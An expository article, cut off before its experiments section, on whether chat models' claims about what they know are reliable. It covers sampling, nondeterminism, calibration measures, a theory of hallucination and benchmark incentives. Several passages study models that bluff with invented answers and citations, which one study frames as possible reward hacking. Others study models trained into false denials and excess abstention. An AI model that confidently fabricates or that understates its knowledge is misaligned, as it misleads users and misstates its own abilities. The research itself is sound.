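# Reliability of Language Model Self-Reports About What They Know

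## What it means for a chat model to know a subject and to say so

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and a chat model is a language model trained further to hold conversations. Users often ask a chat model what it knows or can do, such as whether it has heard of a certain theorem or could help with an old programming language. The model's answer is a self-report, and it is reliable to the extent that it matches what the model can do when tested.

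Suppose a user asks a chat model whether it knows an obscure notation for concurrent processes, described in a few dozen papers from the 1990s. The model says yes and summarises it correctly. The user regenerates the answer, and this time the model says it is not familiar with the notation. The next day, the user asks again in a new conversation. The model says yes but makes up a summary, including a founder and a central theorem that never existed.

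Whether the model knows the formalism depends on what counts as knowing it. The answers differ partly because of how a model produces text.

### Where an answer comes from

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while people use it. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from the weights alone, without a search or a supplied document. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes the first stage of training, pretraining, as learning to predict the next word across a large body of text. Later stages, some of which use human rankings of sample answers, turn the pretrained model into an assistant.

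The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about 3.5 English characters in Anthropic's Claude models. To produce a reply it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is sampling, and a setting known as temperature controls how much chance enters into it. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

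$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature, the more probability the top-scoring tokens get. If "Yes" and "I'm not familiar" are about equally probable openings, repeated draws will produce both, and in each case the model continues from the opening it drew.

Commercial services return varying answers even at a temperature of 0, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, although the model should then always take the most likely token, leaving nothing to chance. Ordinary users can rarely change the temperature. A University of Virginia glossary lists it as a setting for programmers' access only, and OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* notes that it has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

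The other input is the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces the next token. Anthropic compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. The context usually holds more than the user's question. It tends to start with a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions from whoever runs the service. Earlier messages, memories saved from past conversations and search results may follow.

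This is why the user's second and third attempts are different experiments. The second, made by pressing the button, was a retry that generated a new answer to the same input, so chance alone explains the switch from yes to no. The third, made the next day, was a new session, in which the system prompt, saved memories or available tools may also have changed. If the product had searched the web on the third attempt without showing it, even a correct summary would have revealed little about what is stored in the model's weights.

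### Grades of knowing

At the lowest level of knowledge, a model recognises the name of a formalism well enough to place it in computer science rather than chemistry. It may be able to state one specific fact, such as who introduced the formalism. It must know much more to answer most of a specialist's questions, and more still to apply the formalism to a problem, such as correctly describing two processes that share a printer.

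Models can fall between these grades. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, recounts three years of asking newly released models about the USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have idiosyncratic titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. If it had said that it knew the contest, that would have been true of the name but almost nothing else. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen titles from the 2023 contest, all of them correct.

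Li also compared how often models got an entity's name right with how often they got its founding year right. The two rates were close for obscure entities (30% and 26%) but further apart for prominent ones (73% and 47%), although the prominent group held only 39 questions. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but seldom mentions the year it opened. So a familiar-sounding name is weak evidence of detailed knowledge, and on these figures it is most misleading when the subject is fairly well known.

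Models are also much more likely to recall one correct answer to a question than all of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, with separate scores for recalling any verified answer and for recalling every documented answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every answer 5.5% of the time on average, while the best open model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time.

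A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, even when the subject is a common one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025 could define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then apply them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, models still failed 40% of the time to produce a valid example under given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit one properly. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept on roughly 28% of items, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. These models are old now, and the exact rates will have changed. The test's design matters more here because a human examiner would normally accept a correct definition as proof of understanding, and for these models it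 was poor proof.

Even knowing a single fact needs a definition. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked a model four differently worded questions about each fact, two in the direction the source text stated it and two in reverse. They sampled eight answers to each question. The model counted as knowing the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions were right. The hypothetical model, with one good summary in three attempts, falls well short of that standard.

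A denial can also be partly true. A model that says "I'm not familiar with it" may recognize the subject's name but be unable to solve problems in the subject. In that case, the user who got the denial received the most useful of the three answers.

### Four kinds of self-report

"I know X" is a knowledge claim about a whole subject. It doesn't specify a level of knowledge, so nobody can mark it right or wrong until they choose a set of questions and a pass mark.

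A model can say "I could answer this" before it answers a question, and "My answer is probably right" about an answer it has already given. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the notation that much later work uses for these two claims. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly when it samples at temperature 1. P(True) is the probability that a particular sampled answer is correct. The correct value of P(IK) can be measured by sampling many answers and counting the share that are right, so if seven in ten are right, it is 0.7. The correct value of P(True) is either 1 or 0, because a given answer is either right or wrong.

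Kadavath and colleagues mostly computed P(IK) from the model's internals, using a small classifier that they added to the model. Verbalized confidence, a figure or phrase that the model writes in its reply, is a different signal and can differ in quality.

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it is ignorant or unsure. Declining to give instructions for a weapon is refusal, and a model may refuse on a subject it knows thoroughly. Papers use these terms differently. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its title, while the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) also counts declining on grounds of human values as abstention, and Li classifies every "I don't know" as refusal.

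A model that declines to answer a question may still have the knowledge to answer it. On one of Li's harder sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the time, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15% of the time. The newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. Li attributes most of the difference to a more cautious policy, but concedes that the older model's answers make this plausible and don't prove it.

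### Why rare subjects are the hard case

A user has most reason to ask "do you know X?" when X is a niche subject, and these are the subjects that models have the least knowledge of in their parameters. Researchers call them the long tail, meaning the many subjects that each appear in only a few documents.

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of each trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with ten thousand. The rare questions do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the background text in front of them did best on the rarest. Kandpal and colleagues also trained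 a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell markedly on the questions that originally had many documents, which suggests a causal link.

Around the same time, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions ranked by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. Model size seemed to help very little on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Models with 6 billion and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 19%.

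Model size makes a bigger difference over a wider range of sizes. Li tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and found that each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 percentage points to scores on questions spanning seven levels of obscurity. Storage capacity is a reason to expect something like this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model stores about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. An arbitrary fact such as a founding year, one of some 500 possibilities, takes about 9 bits and can't be derived by reasoning. A model with room for more facts stores more of the obscure ones, but every model has a limit.

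Li sorted the questions into levels by which models failed them, so showing that obscurity causes failure requires an independent measure, such as citation counts. On questions about 345 computer scientists, 140 models answered correctly 7% of the time on average for those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of the time for those with 10,000 or more. Citations and a related index explained only about a third of the variation. Models did far better on people known for a widely used tool than those people's citation counts would suggest. For example, every model in the analysis recognised Tri Dao, who created the FlashAttention software and had about 3,000 citations. Li concludes that the deciding factor is how many training documents state the specific fact under the specific name. This is an inference, because the training data of most of these models is secret.

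Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged 9.4% of the questions in Li's first version as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, mostly because several people shared a name. They judged the core idea sound but the headline estimates of model size unreliable. Li agreed and removed 89 questions from the scoring, but the citation analysis still includes all 345 researchers. The citation database had mixed up some of the highly cited people whom models seemed not to know, so the link between researchers' prominence and whether models know them is probably somewhat stronger than the published result.

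Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested stored rare facts in their weights nearly as often as popular ones, but recalled the rare facts much less often when asked. The gap in recall was often above 25 points.

Models differ in how their answers change when they know less about a subject. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared what models stated about entities of low, middle and high popularity. GPT-5.4 covered 39% of the reference facts for the most popular entities and 24% for the least popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%. With DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy dropped substantially as well, from 63% for popular entities to 51% for obscure ones.

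Li's figures for outright failure differ even more. When GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly at the three hardest levels, it gave a false answer instead of admitting ignorance 98 to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5, from the same developer a generation later, did so 3 to 4% of the time. The same gap in knowledge can therefore lead to either a made-up summary or an honest denial of knowing the subject.

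Users also can't easily test a model's knowledge of a niche subject by having it write the questions. When Li asked GPT-5 to write questions at set levels of obscurity, about 82% fell in the two easiest levels regardless of the instructions, so questions on a niche subject have to come from outside the model.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence on test questions can match correctness in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term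 from psychology.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With *N* answers in *B* bins, and *n<sub>b</sub>* of them in bin *b*,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

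A score of zero is perfect. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance.

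Suppose a model answers ten questions, gives 80% confidence each time, and gets eight right. All ten answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so ECE is 0. All 8 × 2 = 16 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the two errors.

A second model also gets eight answers right, but it assigns 65% confidence to each of those and 55% to each of the two it gets wrong. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. Its calibration is very poor, with an ECE of 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.39. Kadavath and colleagues also use the Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, which rewards both good ranking and good calibration. The first model scores 0.160 and the second 0.159, so models with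 opposite faults can get nearly the same Brier score.

Ten questions is also a very small sample. A model that is right only 60% of the time in the long run will get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six, and would then look well calibrated at 80% by luck.

Whether poor discrimination or poor calibration matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants to know which of a model's answers to check needs discrimination, while someone deciding whether to rely on the model at all needs calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) considers a loss of discrimination more serious, because bad calibration leads users to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with zero discrimination gives them no information about which answers are correct. It also warns that discrimination depends heavily on how well the model performs the underlying task, so a difference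 in AUROC between a strong model and a weak one may not reflect self-knowledge at all.

The same test applies to a plain "I know X", even though it has no percentage attached. A researcher can ask a model whether it knows each of many subjects, examine it on each at a chosen level, and check whether it passes more often on the subjects it claims to know. A model that claims to know every subject has an AUROC of 0.5, however many exams it passes.

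A model can also be better at one kind of self-report than another. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) separately scores the forecast a model makes before answering and the verdict it gives afterwards. One model had an AUROC of 0.76 for the forecast and 0.87 for the verdict, while another had 0.81 and 0.77 respectively. Five of six models in the appendix ranked their answers tolerably well by how likely they were to be right, but their stated confidence didn't match their accuracy. When such a model gives an answer 90% confidence, that answer is more likely to be right than one given 70%, but neither percentage can be read as the share of such answers that are right.

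## Theory: how sampling and training produce conflicting claims

How often a retry turns a model's "yes" into a "no" depends on how close the probabilities of the two answers are. Training affects how close these probabilities are and which is higher.

### How a small lead produces conflicting answers

Suppose a reply can open in only two ways, one leading to a knowledge claim and the other to a denial, and the "yes" opening scores *d* points above the "no" opening. With only two candidates, the sampling formula reduces to

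$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}/T}+e^{z_{\text{no}}/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With a lead of 0.4 and a temperature of 1, the chance of "yes" is about 0.60. Five retries all come out "yes" about 8% of the time and all "no" about 1% of the time. The rest of the time they conflict:

$$1 - 0.6^5 - 0.4^5 \approx 0.91$$

Disagreement is common even when the model strongly favors one answer. If it has a 95% chance of answering "yes", five retries will produce conflicting answers about 23% of the time.

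| Lead of "yes" (*d*) | Chance of "yes" at *T* = 1 | Two retries conflict | Five retries conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 48% | 91% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 47% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 10% | 23% |

Lowering the temperature reduces conflicting answers, but they remain common until the temperature is very low. At a temperature of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives "yes" 69% of the time, and five retries still produce conflicting answers 84% of the time. That rate drops below 10% only at a temperature of about 0.1 or lower.

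The scores depend on everything in the context, so rewording the question changes *d*. Suppose "Do you know this notation?" gives a lead of 0.4 and "Are you really familiar with this notation?" gives −0.4. The chance of "yes" falls from 60% to 40%, which a user who asks each question once could easily miss. At temperature 0, the same change turns a certain "yes" into a certain "no". If the lead had started at 2.94, the same drop of 0.8 would have left the chance of "yes" at about 90%. Wording matters most when the model is nearly balanced between the two answers, and a different system prompt or saved memories in a new session can then change the answer too.

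Real replies are more complicated. Many openings lead to a "yes", including "Certainly" and "I do", and their probabilities add up. Some replies start neutrally and commit to an answer only several sentences in. Many current models also write a reasoning passage before they answer, and that passage is sampled too. Suppose half of a model's reasoning passages happen to include a correct detail, giving "yes" a lead of 3, and the other half include none, giving "no" a lead of 3. After any one passage, the model has about a 95% chance of giving the favored answer, yet across retries it says "yes" half the time. Lowering the temperature for the final word alone would not make this model consistent. The formula still shows that a model with fixed weights can give conflicting reports without forgetting anything in between.

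### How the opening shapes the rest

A language model assigns a probability to a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it. For a reply made up of tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, this gives

$$P(\text{reply}) = P(x_1)\times P(x_2 \mid x_1)\times \cdots \times P(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

Once the model has sampled "Yes", that word is part of the context for everything that follows. In ordinary writing, "Yes, I know it" usually comes before a description, so a description becomes likely whether or not the model has the facts for one. After "I'm not familiar with that", the model is likely to ask for more details, and any facts stored in the weights go unused. The model can still reverse itself, but the opening makes that less likely.

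A small difference in the opening can thus lead to a made-up summary in one answer and a flat denial in another. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example that fits this pattern. They asked three chat products what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". ChatGPT first noted that the letters could mean different things, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Both answers were wrong, as was Claude's. ChatGPT invented an answer despite its cautious opening, so an early commitment can't be the whole cause of invention.

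### Why temperature zero can still give different answers

At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time, however small that answer's lead over the alternatives. Thinking Machines tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

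The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When a model answers, the order of the additions is affected by the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size varies with traffic, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel processors for finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that the calculations a model runs when answering don't have this problem, and that repeating one on the same input gives the same result. When Thinking Machines switched to software that fixed the order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical.

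Caching also causes variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this effect by sending requests one at a time, which ruled out any influence from other users' traffic. A server with a cache reuses work it has already done on the beginning of a prompt, and this changes how it divides up the remaining calculation. Programmers can sometimes fix a seed, the number that determines the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only sampling and doesn't remove these numerical effects.

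*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding significantly changed token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly affected those near 0 or 1, so rounding can shift a 60–40 split between "yes" and "no". At temperature 0, a small rounding error probably wouldn't change the answer if one token led by 0.4, but it might if the lead were only 0.001. A long reasoning passage adds to the risk because it contains many more places where two tokens might be almost tied, and a different choice at any of them can change the final lead of "yes" over "no".

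Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so reduces throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the Thinking Machines method initially reduced a server's throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced it by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could slow down every request in its batch, reducing throughput by 56%, and suggested that this is why operators mostly keep the method for debugging. More recently, *CoRun* (2026) got repeatable output by controlling the shape of each calculation, with 15 to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant method.

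Making repeatable output easier to achieve would not make self-reports more accurate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output altogether, on the grounds that variation is valuable in itself. A simpler reason for caution with self-reports is that users would no longer see answers vary, which is the one visible sign that a model was close to answering differently. For example, a model with a lead of 0.4 for "yes" over "no" would say "yes" every time on a fully repeatable server at temperature 0.

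### Why pretraining leads to confident errors

Sampling explains why answers vary, but a model that lacked a fact could in principle give "I don't know" nearly all the probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models so often fail to do this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Because of the instruction, each answer was in effect a claim to know the date, and the three claims contradicted each other.

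Their argument connects producing answers with an easier task, judging them. Take all the plausible responses to a question and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now build a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It counts as accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err<sub>judge</sub> is the share of items the model misjudges, and err is the share of its own generated responses that are false, then

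$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down.

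The factor of 2 follows from the two ways of misjudging a response. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, while each error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Accepting an error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generation as to the error rate in judging. If the model rejects a valid response, it has given too little probability to a response that occurs in the training text. A calibrated model still has to give its rejected responses about as much total probability as they have in that text. Few of them can be valid, so most of this probability goes to errors.

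A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong replies is about 0.005. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items must generate false answers at least 19% of the time, because the lower bound is about twice the misjudgment rate minus this ratio. This holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

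For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete limit. Let *sr* be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model will be wrong on at least about 18% of birthday questions.

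The bound uses facts seen once in training as a guide to how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. A model may have memorised the once-seen facts, so the bound doesn't mean it gets them wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. If a naturalist has seen many species a single time, many more are probably still unseen. Similarly, if a niche subject's details each appear in only one document, its literature probably contains many other details that never reached the training data. The bound is an average over a range of questions, so it can't predict the error rate for one particular formalism.

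The bound is also a minimum, and models can make many more errors than that. Other documents usually mention a published book or article several times, so the bound for errors about references is low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues suggests that these errors come from the models themselves, which are less reliable than a plain database of titles would be.

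The theory also explains the invented summary better than the "yes" before it, because its general bound is strongest for questions with many wrong answers and few right ones. Once the questioner has fixed what counts as knowing, "Do you know this notation?" has one right answer and one wrong one, and the bound gives no useful minimum error rate. For two-choice questions, Kalai and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the model errs at least as often as the best judge that could be built from the same family of models. A model's "yes" is therefore only as reliable as its ability to tell subjects it knows from subjects it doesn't, and experiments are needed to measure that ability.

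All these results describe models straight after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. It would be badly calibrated as a predictor of ordinary text, but a developer might gladly accept that. Later training could move a chat model in that direction, so Kalai and colleagues had to explain why chat models still hallucinate so often.

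### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose and tune models by test scores, and that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On such tests, a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores more on average by guessing than by declining. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a grading guide that could give 3 or 4 points out of 10 for admitting ignorance and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some invented facts.

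The 2026 paper shows how this affects a ranking, using two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and rarely declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

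Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Let *t* be the confidence a user wants before the model answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, and the 2026 paper has the correct figure.)

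Several scoring schemes set the same threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every score by 1 − *t*, which keeps the penalty from growing without limit as the threshold nears 100%. In their 2026 experiments, Kalai and colleagues instead gave partial credit for declining to answer, because they found it easier to explain.

| Scoring rule, for a threshold of 75% | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Worth answering when confidence exceeds |
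|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Penalty, rescaled | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| Credit for declining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 75% |

### How training can teach too much denial

The same arithmetic can also lead a model to understate what it knows. If a developer trains a model with a penalty of 9 points for each error, the best policy is to answer only when more than 90% sure. A model with an 80% chance of being right should decline, because answering would lose a point on average. That caution may suit a medical product, but a model trained with one fixed penalty may be just as cautious about a pub quiz question. If it expresses its caution as "I'm not familiar with this", it makes a false statement about a subject it mostly knows.

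A language model that says it doesn't know an answer may still have some knowledge of it. When Kalai and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions, and its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. But its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Most of the refusals were therefore sensible for a user who wants even modest reliability, which makes the result weaker evidence that GPT-5-mini was too cautious overall.

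A denial can also become hard for training to correct. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, examine a widely used method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the score of one response, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

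where $\bar R$ is the group's average score and σ<sub>R</sub> its standard deviation, a measure of spread. When every response gets the same score, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In He and colleagues' training runs, groups of this kind gradually came to outnumber all others.

Many of those groups would have been uniformly right, which is harmless. But a group of eight denials also provides no training signal. Suppose a model could answer a question correctly but denies knowing the subject 95% of the time. About 66% of groups of eight will contain only denials. At a 99% denial rate, the figure is 92%. The correct answer is seldom sampled, so it is seldom rewarded, and the denial persists. He et al. did not test for this problem, but it follows from the method they describe, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer could get stuck in the same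 way.

It is hard to teach a model how cautious to be with this method. Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong and half are denials. Dividing by the spread of scores gives the wrong responses a weight of −1 and the denials +1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects training only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and denials, and such groups were rare. A developer might therefore raise the penalty for a risky use and find that the model behaves much as before.

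### Objections to the incentive theory

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that the whole account rests on a mistake about what models do. It says a model never chooses between answering and holding back, but only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but it must still produce some. This is right about the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. The share of questions GPT-5-mini declined fell from 63% to 1.5% when only the instructions changed. The objection is stronger against the idea that a model declines because it has recognised its own ignorance, since a reward for declining would also teach it to decline questions that merely look difficult.

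Another criticism concerns how the theory defines a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024, a fact is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. That version also left out questions and admissions of ignorance. The 2025 paper adds both and allows any chosen set of responses to count as valid, though it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that real text, which does contain errors, would only make hallucination worse.

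The claim about incentives is harder to test, because a model that can't recall a fact and a model that has learned to bluff may give the same false answer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate the two with 900 questions and twelve open models saved at different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source. If models invented references only because they couldn't retrieve the real ones, they should behave much the same on questions with obscure sources as on questions with none.

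Later training raised the overall rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the later-stage models than in the pretrained ones. Both results fit the incentive theory. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting data, that later training would increase invention most where it was most tempting. The first analysis, which had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, did not find this. A second, with fifteen models and an 83% chance, did not find it either. Models trained to follow instructions might also supply citations simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" to be a product of reward, and that settling the matter would require changing the reward during training.

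### Tests of the proposed remedy

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule would stop tests from discouraging caution. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers conflicted. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. Grok 4, for example, fell from 49% to 36%. When the question included the scoring rule and each error lost a point, the safeguard raised all four scores, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

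The models also declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a more cautious system, but not that developers would adopt the rule or that models trained under it would become more reliable.

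Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a more discouraging result. They told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, yet the models almost never declined, even on the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also applied the scoring rule themselves, discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models on that exam, so their stated confidence held some usable information. Those scores were all still below zero, which means the confidence was often too high as well.

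The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different models and questions. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when no penalty was mentioned, but it was among the models that kept answering Wang and colleagues' exam questions when the penalty was severe. It may have learned to be cautious about short questions on obscure facts without learning to weigh stakes in general. The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model declines. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. When the experimenters tried 20 other wordings at a required confidence of 100%, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80% of the time.

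He and colleagues put the scoring rule into training itself. Another group had tried this earlier, but their model behaved the same whatever threshold the user requested. He and colleagues removed the division by the spread, so that larger penalties carried more weight, and gradually scaled down the largest penalties to keep training stable. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their small model, built on Qwen3-4B, declined about 19% of questions at a requested confidence of 10% and about 49% at a requested confidence of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

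The model missed its accuracy targets by the most on SimpleQA, where it could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly when it had to answer them all. Its accuracy fell an average of 38 percentage points short of the requested levels, compared with 39 for a model trained in the ordinary way. It lost only about half as many points as that model under the scoring rule, presumably because training had made it answer fewer questions about obscure facts. It had not become much better at picking out the few facts it knew.

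## Experiments that repeat, reword or invent the question

We can't work out from theory how close the chat models people use are to an even balance between "yes" and "no". The most direct test is to ask the same question many times and count the conflicting answers.

### Repeating the question

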